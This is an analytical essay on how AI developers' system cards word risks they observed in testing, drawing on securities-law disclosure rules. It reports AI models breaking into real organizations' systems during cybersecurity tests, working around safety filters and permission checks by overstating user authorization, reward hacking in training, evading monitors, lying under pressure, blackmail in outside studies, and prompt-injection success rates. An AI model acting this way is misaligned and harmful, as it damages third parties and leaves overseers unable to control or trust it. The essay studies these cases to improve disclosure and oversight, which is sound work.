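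The SEC does not appear to have made a formal proposal on risk factors as of early December 2026. When Goodwin's *Revisiting Regulation S-K* (2026) reviewed the comments in April, the SEC had proposed no amendments in response. Its agenda then scheduled a proposal on the "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices" for October, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). Such dates are tentative, and BCLP's *SEC 2026 Regulatory Agenda Continues Focus on Easing Disclosure Requirements* notes that the previous agenda had aimed for April. On November 13, the SEC issued a different proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026). It would be the largest revision of the rules on executive pay since 2006, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026), but it would not amend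 the risk-factor rule, Item 105.

### Factual errors and break-ins

The warning "The model may make factual errors" is much like Gap's. Every developer has watched its models make such errors, and nearly all users know that models make them. Readers would learn nothing new from the addition "and it did so in testing", though they might learn something from an error rate.

The warning "The model may enter other organizations' systems" is different because most software never breaks into anything, so a reader has no reason to assume that the model already has. A single confirmed case would change what a customer lets the model connect to and what a regulator asks about it.

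A rare discrete event can also matter more than a common one. Suppose a model gets a date wrong in one task out of 100, and each mistake costs $5 to correct. The expected cost of these mistakes is 5 cents per task. If the same model breaks into another organization's system in one task out of 100,000, and each break-in costs $1 million, the expected cost of the break-ins is $10 per task, 200 times as much. A developer can't show that a behavior is immaterial just by showing that it is rare.

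The invented warning that a model "may take actions the user did not authorize" is harder to classify. The developer could cite *Gap* and argue that any model able to operate a computer sometimes exceeds its instructions, that the developer's system cards have carried the same sentence for years, and that nobody would take it to mean that this model never does so. This argument is fairly good for readers who already know these things. It weakens as the warning gets more specific, and would probably fail for "the model may delete files without permission." Developers therefore have a reason to prefer vague warnings, which mislead readers less only because they tell them less.

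However, reusing old wording should be a weaker defense for a system card than it was for Gap. Investors expect a company to repeat its risk factors every year because its business stays mostly the same. A system card describes a new model that the developer has just tested, so readers can reasonably expect even a familiar sentence to reflect the new results.

What counts as common knowledge also depends on the reader and the date. An AI researcher might regard unauthorized deletions as a known weakness of all current models, while a hospital manager buying a model for the first time might never have heard of them. If nearly every model deleted files and nearly every buyer knew it, "may" would suggest very little about any particular model. Until then, a developer that treats the risk as common knowledge assumes knowledge that many of its readers don't have.

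### Pricing shares and granting access

The comparison with securities law is weaker on materiality than on wording, because investors and readers of system cards make different decisions. Investors decide what a share is worth, and Atkins argues that information is material only if it helps them evaluate their financial returns. By that standard, 40 deletions in a test could easily be immaterial to the developer's shareholders. If the developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, losing a $2 million contract over the deletions would reduce it by only 0.01%, while the hospital could lose patient records it can't replace.

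Regulators may care about events that cause no losses. If a model entered another company's network during a test and the developer stopped it within a minute, investors might reasonably ignore the episode, but a regulator would want to know how the model got in and whether the developer was right to trust its controls. A materiality standard for system cards would have to cover decisions about use and oversight, so it would require developers to disclose some things that securities law doesn't.

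Securities lawyers also have share prices as evidence of materiality. They can argue over what it means that Facebook's price did not move in 2015 and fell 18% in 2018. System cards have no equivalent measure, so the evidence would have to come from experiments on readers' decisions.

In securities cases, share prices also strengthen the defense that a fact was already public, because professional investors follow the news closely and their trades can move the price for everyone else, including people who never saw the story. A hospital manager who missed a trade magazine's report that a model deletes files has no similar help, and she will configure the model as if nobody had reported it.

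## When an AI behavior counts as already observed

Premise 2 is that the developer has observed the behavior it warns about, and knows that it has. In the file-deletion case, the developer's 40 logs are enough to establish this. Real test records are less clear. A developer might have seen only a milder form of the behavior, or seen it only in an early checkpoint, or it might have recorded the behavior in a log that nobody has opened.

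### Six intrusions during testing

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the computer systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six such runs, which the company found in a review of 141,006. All six were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which evaluators hide a piece of data on a simulated network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

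In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of live records. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model entered a third organization's systems but stopped after writing in its reasoning that they were real.

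A system card might warn that a Claude model "may access systems without authorization". Whether that behavior counts as already observed depends on how broadly one defines it, which model showed it, whether the test provoked it, whether it happened in a real setting, and whether the developer has since fixed it.

### How broadly to describe the behavior

Whether a behavior counts as already observed depends on how specifically it is described. Every model has at some point done something undesirable, so under a broad enough description nearly every warning is about something already observed. A developer could also describe the behavior so narrowly that almost nothing counts. For example, if its model deleted a law firm's archive in a test, the developer could still say that the model had never deleted a hospital's archive.

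News coverage of the July incidents had this problem. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* was corrected to explain that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment. They used a connection that people had left open. The July incidents therefore count as observations of a Claude model entering outside systems without authorization, but not of one breaking out of a sealed environment. OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its own models had broken out of a sealed environment.

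"Recklessness" is a harder case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's September follow-up, attributes the intrusions partly to recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It notes that earlier system cards had described milder forms. The June card for Mythos 5, for instance, stated that the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" for a user's goals. Anthropic had already plainly disclosed the behavior at that level of description. But few readers would have gathered from that sentence that the model might enter a stranger's database, and Anthropic considers the intrusions more serious than anything its cards had reported.

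One workable rule is to treat two events as the same behavior if the same precaution would prevent both. Withdrawing a model's permission to delete files would protect a hospital's temporary files and its whole archive, so deleting either without permission counts as the same behavior. Sending an unrequested email is a different behavior because the hospital would have to block it separately. Recklessness inside a customer's own systems and intrusion into someone else's are also different, because cutting off the model's internet access would prevent the intrusion but leave the customer's own files exposed. The developer would still have to report how severe each event was, since the rule doesn't cover severity.

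### Which model did it

A developer tests many versions of a model before releasing one. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic saw the most severe misbehavior only in earlier versions of that model. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. It failed 0.8% of the time on a test of destructive actions, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25% for Opus 4.5.

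If only an early checkpoint did something, "the model did this in testing" would mislead readers by making the product seem worse than the evidence shows. "An earlier version did this, and the final version did not in 5,000 runs" would be accurate. Saying only that the model "may" do this is tolerable only if the developer has good evidence that the final version differs, which requires more than a handful of runs without the behavior.

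Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are harder to separate, because they are the same trained model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 entered the security company's systems when Anthropic ran it without the safeguards against hacking that Fable 5 has. The tendency belongs to the trained model, so it is present in both. But Anthropic later ran Fable 5's safeguards over the records of the July incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. It would therefore be false to say that Fable 5 entered a company's systems, but warning only that it "may enter outside systems" would conceal a relevant event. The card would have to report that the underlying model did so in a test without safeguards, and that Fable 5's safeguards would have stopped it.

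An older model's behavior is weaker evidence still, and citing it alone can mislead, as with Funko's 2019 write-down.

### Whether the test provoked it

A developer might say that an attack during a capture-the-flag exercise is elicited behavior and reveals little about ordinary use, because the model was told to attack. Anthropic considers the July behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct a cyberattack.

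That objection is fair for the attacking, but not for the choice of target. Nobody told the models to attack a real company, though nobody told them which systems were off limits either. A test can prompt one part of a behavior and not another, and here the unprompted part is what would worry an outside organization. An accurate sentence would separate the two: "When told to attack a simulated target, the model also attacked real ones."

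Behavior in ordinary work can count for more than behavior in a test designed to elicit it, even when it is much rarer and less dramatic. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This and related misbehavior occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Nobody had designed those tasks to elicit the behavior, so a warning that Mythos 5.1 "may exceed its permissions" would describe something that had already happened in actual use.

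### Whether the setting was simulated or real

Securities courts separate a triggering event from its consequence, and the same distinction applies to simulations. In the file-deletion test, the model deleted files, but they were copies, so nobody lost anything. "The model may delete files" therefore warns of an event already observed, while "customers may lose files" warns of a harm that hasn't occurred.

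The July tests used fictional companies, but the systems that the models entered belonged to real organizations. Although the models' written reasoning often treated everything as part of the exercise, the harm to those organizations was real. It is less clear what we can learn from the runs about how a model would act if it were certain that its target was real.

Anthropic investigated this by replaying the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to its plan, with altered evidence. When the evidence suggested a real network, the share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. The model dropped its original route only when a line of text stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the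 same thing in 22% of replays.

These replays were themselves simulations, and they began partway through a run that had already gone wrong. Still, they weaken the defense that the model acted as it did only because it believed it was in a simulation. A developer that wants to use that defense should test whether the behavior stops when the model has good evidence that the situation is real.

### Whether a later fix removed it

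A behavior fixed before release has still been observed, but it may no longer be relevant to the released model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during the training of Mythos Preview that the model was exploiting flaws in its training tasks to earn rewards. For example, it added excessive disclaimers to its answers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned to do this, and changed the tasks. Customers received a version that did not descend from the misbehaving one, so leaving the episode out of a system card would probably mislead few of them.

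Most fixes reduce a behavior without eliminating it. For the September follow-up, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that resembled the incidents and could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted how many runs, out of 150, included at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside party's system or deceiving a person. The share was 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but a card for Mythos 5.1 still couldn't present the behavior as only a possibility.

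The research model that stopped by itself shows how easily a developer could mistake luck for a fix. It was the newest of the three models, and in July Anthropic wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it wanted more testing before concluding this. When Anthropic later replayed the run from the moment the model had stopped, the model backed off in only about 5.5% of replays. A developer that relies on a fix should report the original event, the changes it made, and how many runs it used to test them.

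### What one event implies, and what none does

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 test runs, and customers use it 10 million times a day. If use resembles the test, the expected number of events is 1,000 a day. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single event, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 events a day to about 5,600.

Another developer runs its model 1,000 times and sees nothing. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no events in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

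*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

For 1,000 runs this gives the 0.3% limit from the file-deletion case, which at 10 million uses allows 30,000 events a day.

| Runs without an event | Highest rate not ruled out | Events a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

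A developer that saw no events in a small test has ruled out less than one that saw a single event in a much larger test. The first developer's card might still look better, because the developer could truthfully say it had not observed the behavior. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of catching it, and the developer would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. Whether a developer has "observed" a rare behavior therefore depends partly on how many runs it tested, and "not observed" means little without that number.

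### Why test rates don't transfer to use

Both calculations assume that use resembles the test, which it usually doesn't, because evaluators choose difficult situations on purpose. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behavior, and the company doesn't know how often the conditions that produced it, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, occur in real work. The daily number depends heavily on that frequency. If Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in 33% of uses with those conditions, 10 million uses a day would produce about three events if one use in a million had them, and 330 if one in 10,000 did.

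Anthropic's more basic caution about the simulated results is that in every run in which Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action, its reasoning included the correct statement that the environment was fake. If something in the test gave this away, the model's inference was justified and the result is less worrying. A model that recognizes a test could also behave better in it than in actual use.

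Tests can also miss things. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A thousand clean runs on other exercises would have provided little evidence about that combination. Customers connect models to systems that no evaluator has thought of, so they will produce many other untested combinations.

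The runs may not be independent either. In one test of Fable 5.1, attackers hid malicious instructions in web pages, making 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Anthropic reports that none succeeded when its strongest safeguards were on. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, this result suggests a success rate below about 0.27%. But if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides evidence closer to that from 110 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested.

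Measured rates depend heavily on the test setup. Six intrusions in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 0.004%. In separate tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. The second rate is about 5,000 times the first, but the larger set of runs covered several models and many exercises, while AISI's covered one model with internet access, and the two counts defined a bad outcome differently. Neither rate predicts how often a customer's model will break into a company.

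Test counts are still worth reporting because they prove that a model is capable of the behavior and let readers compare models on the same test. A card should present them as results of that test, with enough detail for readers to judge how closely the test resembles their own use.

### What a card could have said before and after the review

Premise 2 also requires that the developer know what its model did. For months, Anthropic had records of the intrusions but did not know about them. The earliest of the six runs dated from April 2026. Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5 on June 9 and began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote in a blog post that OpenAI's incident had inspired Anthropic to double-check its logs. Anthropic later acknowledged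 that before the review, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

Anthropic didn't say in July when the Mythos 5 run took place, but it later described all the incidents as part of evaluations it regularly runs before release. If the run took place before June 9, the card could have included any of the following statements.

- "The model may access outside systems without authorization." This would have matched what the company's staff knew. But many readers would have concluded that it hadn't happened.
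- "We have not observed the model accessing outside systems without authorization." This would also have been true, and would have misled readers more.
- "We searched a sample of our cybersecurity transcripts for unauthorized access to outside systems and found none. We have not searched the rest." If the company had searched its sample for this, the statement would have been both true and fair. A reader would have learned that nobody knew.

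The company had identified all three incidents by July 24, and after that the first two sentences would have been indefensible. It could fairly have written that Mythos 5 entered a real company's systems in one run, without its usual safeguards and after being told that it had no internet access. It should have reported Opus 4.7's four runs separately.

The company's first search, in July, missed a set of transcripts that it found in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The transcripts showed a fourth incident, in January 2026, when an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 entered an outside party's systems. This raised the total to seven runs in four incidents and moved the date of the earliest known incident back by three months. The company could still accurately say that its July search had found six runs, but not that only six had occurred.

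Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed too. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* repeated this account. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. A card written in August could easily have had an accurate count of the incidents but a poor explanation of them, so developers have good reason to be firmer about what a model did than about why it did it.

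METR published a useful example of how to report a partial search. On August 31, METR (2026) wrote that it had conducted an "initial scan" of its own evaluations and "currently" had no evidence of AI agents hacking outside parties, and it promised a fuller update. Readers can tell that METR looked, that the search was preliminary and that the answer might change. The statement would have been more useful with the number of transcripts and the search method, since Anthropic's first scan shows how a search can miss things.

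### Whether unread logs are an excuse

The argument for excusing the developer is that nobody can report what they don't know, and nobody can read everything. At 15 minutes per transcript, one person would need about 35,000 hours to read all 141,006, or nearly 18 years at 2,000 hours a year. Fifteen minutes would also be far too short for the incident runs, because the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each one.

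Automated searches are faster, but even a careful one can miss an intrusion. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, also an AI model, treated this as true. With the model's reasoning removed from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

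But Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, and once it did search for incidents, it found three within a day. It had found all four before it scanned 481 million transcripts, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that it needed a search of that size to discover them. In the larger search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged and found no other incidents as severe. Anthropic wrote that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

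The developer was also the party best placed to look for the behavior. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported for the Associated Press that two of the affected organizations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. Customers and regulators had no access to the transcripts. Outside review can help, but it depends on the developer's permission. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes one such arrangement from October.

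Excusing every developer that didn't know about a behavior would also reward developers for not checking their logs. Suppose two developers have identical models and identical logs, but only one reads the logs. Under this rule, that developer would have to report an alarming count, while the other could write that the behavior "may" occur.

How much a developer should search depends on how serious the behavior would be, how likely the test is to produce it, and how much effort the search takes. Searching 141,006 transcripts for every factual error would be hard to justify, but a search for contact with outside systems is easier to justify when the tests instruct capable models with their safeguards off to break into systems. By that standard, reviewing only a sample was not enough, although this is clearer after the summer of 2026 than it was in the spring. A court might consider similar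 facts when deciding whether a company had been reckless enough to establish scienter.

A developer that has searched only part of its records can keep its system card from misleading readers by saying so in one sentence. It can do this without knowing what the unread logs contain, regardless of how a court would assign blame.

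## How recent system cards and a prospectus word observed risks

Once a developer knows what its model did in testing, it still has to put it into words. In the file-deletion case, where a model deleted files without permission in 40 of 1,000 runs, the developer has four options:

- State the observation plainly: "In testing, the model deleted files without permission."
- Give a conditional warning with the result beside it, meaning in the same paragraph or the one before or after.
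- Give the warning in one place and the result elsewhere in the document.
- Give the warning and leave out the result, although the developer knew it at the time.

Shareholders accused Facebook and Funko of leaving the result out. Putting it outside the summary can have the same effect on someone who reads only the summary.

Classifying a passage requires finding the conditional word, identifying the behavior it concerns, and looking for test results on that behavior, first in the same document and then in the developer's other publications. Counting the words is only a first step, because some uses are not warnings about the model's behavior. xAI's seven-page *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) contains "may" eight times, "might" twice, "can" twice and "could" not at all. Two uses of "may" give users permission to write their own instructions, and two more concern harmful requests rather than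 anything the model does. The four-page summary of Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains these four words three times in total, and only one of those uses is a warning about the model's own conduct.

### Ten passages from four developers

The ten passages below illustrate the classes. They are not a random sample, so the number in each class doesn't show how common it is. Anthropic and OpenAI have published newer cards, for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, and xAI's card is more than a year old. Google's passages come from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and from a text, apparently by Google DeepMind researchers, that the newsletter onexerxes reproduces. Two of OpenAI's passages come from the safety overview and a pre-release post that accompanied the GPT-6 Astra card. The four developers don't include an open-weight developer, such as China's Moonshot,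 so the passages aren't evidence of how such developers write.

| Source | Wording | What the developer had observed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, card | An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 "exploiting a sandbox vulnerability" to read files beyond its test environment | The incident itself, which Anthropic rates as low severity | Stated plainly |
| OpenAI, card | GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol" | The decrease | Stated plainly |
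| Google, report | "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved" | Partial automation of AI research | Stated plainly |
| onexerxes, reproducing Google | "we find that Gemini can take" undesired actions in tests | The actions | Stated plainly, despite "can" |
| Anthropic, card | "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor" | Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at completing covert tasks undetected | Conditional, result beside it |
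| OpenAI, overview | "potential misaligned behavior from our models" | Flags for such behavior in a simulation | Conditional, result beside it |
| OpenAI, pre-release post | monitoring that can stop "potentially unauthorized activity" | The Hugging Face incident | Conditional, result beside it |
| Anthropic, card | A model may do well against known attacks "while remaining vulnerable to novel approaches" | Low success rates for known attacks, much higher ones for adaptive attacks | Conditional, result elsewhere |
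| xAI, card | AI models "may contain propensities that reduce their controllability", such as deception | A dishonesty rate of 47% | Conditional, result elsewhere |
| xAI, card | Training "may cause it to display biases" | An average bias score of 0.79 out of 1 | Conditional, result elsewhere |

### "May be harder to monitor"

OpenAI and Anthropic discuss nearly the same monitoring issue, but OpenAI seems more candid. It writes that its model's monitorability "has decreased", while Anthropic writes that its model "may" be harder to monitor.

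But in the same sentence, Anthropic reports its observation that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in their written reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks without detection. Nobody has yet observed whether people and programs monitoring the model in ordinary use will catch less than before, so "may" is accurate for that question.

A model that completes covert tasks undetected has arguably already shown that it is harder to monitor, at least for the monitor in the test, so "weak evidence" seems too cautious. OpenAI's stronger verb is also open to question, because its finding rests largely on tests in which evaluators told the model to evade monitoring. The two companies described broadly similar evidence with different degrees of confidence. A buyer who compared the cards by their verbs would conclude that OpenAI's model was harder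 to monitor, which neither passage establishes.

### Known attacks and new ones

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that a model will read while working. For example, an email might contain an invisible instruction to forward a month of messages to a stranger. Anthropic cautions that testing a model only on known attacks can give a false sense of security, because the model may do well on those and still be vulnerable to new ones. This caution is about models in general, but Fable 5.1 showed the same pattern in the tests described on the surrounding pages.

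Gray Swan, a company that specializes in such attacks, tested Fable 5.1 against 1,804 known attacks. An attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.3% in coding tasks. Gray Swan also used a program that learns to improve its attacks. In coding tasks, 9.26% of the program's attempts succeeded with Anthropic's dedicated protections off. A stronger version of the program succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. With the protections on, its success rate fell to 12.80%, but it succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

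These rates are higher than customers should expect, because the program trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt.

The conditional wording in that section does little harm because the figures appear within a page or two of the warning. The card's summary is more of a problem. It describes the model as Anthropic's "most robust model to date" on the benchmark of known attacks but omits the results from the adaptive attacker. This is the summary's only statement on the subject, and it is true and contains no "may". But someone who read only the summary would have a better impression of the product's defenses than the full results support. This omission doesn't fit any of the four classes, because they all begin with a warning and the summary doesn't give one.

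When a safety filter suspects a request involves hacking, Fable 5.1 passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger program went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. For this test, it would therefore be accurate to say that the product followed hidden instructions, but not that Fable 5.1 did. A leak would harm a customer equally whichever model sent the messages. Anthropic reports both facts, so readers can judge the model and the product separately.

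### "If there are such biases"

xAI's warning about deception begins with "AI models", so it resembles "dogs may bite" and implies little about Grok. The result comes two pages later. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie, and 63% when it answered without reasoning first.

The passage on political bias is harder to defend, because xAI's tests in the same card had already found bias. xAI writes that it evaluates whether Grok 4 Fast's training may make it biased, and that "if there are such biases", they might affect public discourse, because the model runs on the social network X. In the tests, xAI asked the model paired questions on political topics. Another AI model judged whether the two answers differed in sentiment and scored each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias. The average score was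 0.79.

Because no pair can score above 1, that average of 0.79 means at least 79% of the pairs showed some bias. At least 58% showed significant bias, which scores 1. If no pair scored 0 and a share *x* scored 1, then *x* + 0.5(1 − *x*) = 0.79, so *x* is 58%. Any pair that scored 0 would push *x* higher.

The "if" has the same fault as the rental agent's "if a tire gets punctured", because the condition had already been met. The effect on public discourse was still uncertain, so "may" suited it. In xAI's defense, the score is on the next page of a very short card, and an AI judge's idea of bias might differ from a person's. But xAI could easily have written that the model showed bias on most of the paired questions and that this might affect public discourse.

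An unhedged sentence in the same card is more likely to mislead than either use of "may". xAI writes that instructing the model to be honest reduces deception, and "we implement this mitigation in Grok 4 Fast". In the results on the same page, it writes that the instructions it deploys include nothing explicit about avoiding deception. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Adding such an instruction lowered the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and to 54% without it. A reader who saw only the first statement would think that customers received the version with the 21% rate, when the 47% rate applied unless they added the instruction themselves. xAI does recommend adding it where truthfulness matters.

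The summary of Anthropic's September card describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". This is plainer than anything xAI wrote about deception, but the summary gives no rate, so readers can't tell how far honesty declined. xAI gave a rate but hedged its wording, and readers need both the rate and a plain statement.

### Hedges that a search for "may" would miss

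OpenAI's phrase "potential misaligned behavior" contains none of the four conditional words, but "potential" can suggest just as strongly that nothing has happened. The word is reasonable here because the sentence is about preventing future misbehavior. Just before that sentence, OpenAI reports a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

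The result appears next to the hedged warning, but only as a comparison. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol, which could mean about 10 for Astra and 20 for Sol, or about 1,000 and 2,000. A hospital deciding what to let the model do would need to know the actual counts and how many of the flags were correct, since a flag is a monitor's suspicion and not a confirmed case.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is more direct about the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After its models entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. Without the safeguards that customers get, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The announcement states the 48% plainly, though it concerns a model that OpenAI was replacing with a better one. Astra's 0% is less informative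 than it looks because the announcement doesn't give the number of runs. With 20 runs, for example, a true rate of 14% would still be plausible.

OpenAI uses the hedge better in its pre-release post, where "potentially unauthorized activity" describes what a monitor can stop, because a monitor often has to act before anyone knows whether the activity was authorized. OpenAI also names the Hugging Face incident in the preceding sentence, so readers wouldn't think that its models had never done anything unauthorized.

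Google's passage about Gemini poses the reverse problem for anyone relying on a word search, because it contains "can" but reports a result. The researchers found that the model takes undesired actions in tests even when its reasoning states that the environment is contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes increases the rate. "We find that" removes most of the ambiguity in "can", because researchers don't usually report that something is conceivable as a finding. The heading from Google's October report avoids the ambiguity by stating the finding itself. Google's report is also long. Its summary begins on page 5 and its assessment of cheating and overreach on page 92, so a hedge in the summary on that subject would be far from its evidence.

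### The empty class

None of the ten passages warns that something could happen while omitting a known result showing that it already has. This is only weak evidence that developers don't write such warnings. The passages are a tiny part of documents that together run to hundreds of pages, and readers can detect an omitted result only if the developer or someone else has made it public.

The nearest thing to an example is a reassurance in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, 2026. In the summary, Anthropic repeats its earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk" and adds that Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties". By that day, Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests had identified the three July incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5, the same trained model as Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed the incidents six days later and raised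 its rating of the risk in August.

The Opus 5 summary was literally accurate, since the company had made that assessment. But readers would naturally have taken it to mean that the company knew of nothing that cast doubt on the assessment. In the company's favor, its staff had probably finished the card before the review produced anything, the rating concerned catastrophic harm and not every intrusion, and six days is a short time to investigate and notify the affected organizations. The passage also contains no conditional warning. It still shows how a developer can publish an outdated statement without anyone deciding to conceal anything, because one team is finishing a card while another is reading logs. A sentence saying that a review of the cybersecurity tests was under way would have been enough.

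Outside testers can also reveal what a developer knew. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model that ran without the system-level biological filters customers get. It rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test, and released the model on November 17. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

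If OpenAI's card contained only a warning that the model "may" help with such requests, it would omit a result that OpenAI had known for 18 days. The omission would mislead few customers, because the fix came before release and the product's own filters had held. A regulator might still want to know that the model's own refusals had failed in an early version, since those refusals are the layer that remains if someone gets past the filters. Anyone can check the card on this point against SecureBio's report.

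Academic and independent studies provide a further check. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested frontier models as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations and found that they covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts. The group's earlier work found misaligned behavior, including blackmail, in models from across the industry. Such studies are easiest to run on open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the developers of those models have less control over what becomes public. A developer that wrote "may" about a behavior others had already demonstrated in its model could not credibly claim that nobody had observed it, though it could fairly add that the setting was artificial.

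A published count lets officials ask more specific questions than a warning that Claude "may" enter outside systems would. In a follow-up letter about the July incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered. It also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The discovery of a fourth incident showed that Anthropic could not have correctly affirmed this.

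### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviewers have criticized system cards more for their emphasis and imprecision than for the word "may". Simula compared Anthropic's June card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that the June card presented the model too favorably, and its main example came from UK AI Security Institute tests reported in the card itself. In those tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its behavior. It was also worse than before at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm.

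These results were plain observations under the four classes, and Simula objected to the reassuring headline above them. A headline can thus affect a hurried reader the same way a hedge does, but a rule about conditional words would catch only the hedge. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than the others about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into its training data, though it noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about the leaked material.

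Simula also objected to a safeguard on AI development work that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Anthropic revised the safeguard to pass requests to an Opus model instead, and recorded the change in the card's list of corrections on June 11, two days after publication. One correction deleted the word "further" from a sentence to make clear that this safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others. Since Anthropic corrects its card in this much detail, it can be expected to notice the difference between "may" and "did".

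In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues looked more directly at vague wording. Two annotators collected every statement in OpenAI's August 2025 GPT-5 card about a capability, a missing capability or a threat that OpenAI had reduced. With a third expert, they agreed on 74 such claims. The card didn't list the requirements these claims were meant to satisfy, so they worked them out and arrived at 22. One requirement, on chemical and biological capabilities, had 29 supporting claims, while the requirement that the model be fair had one.

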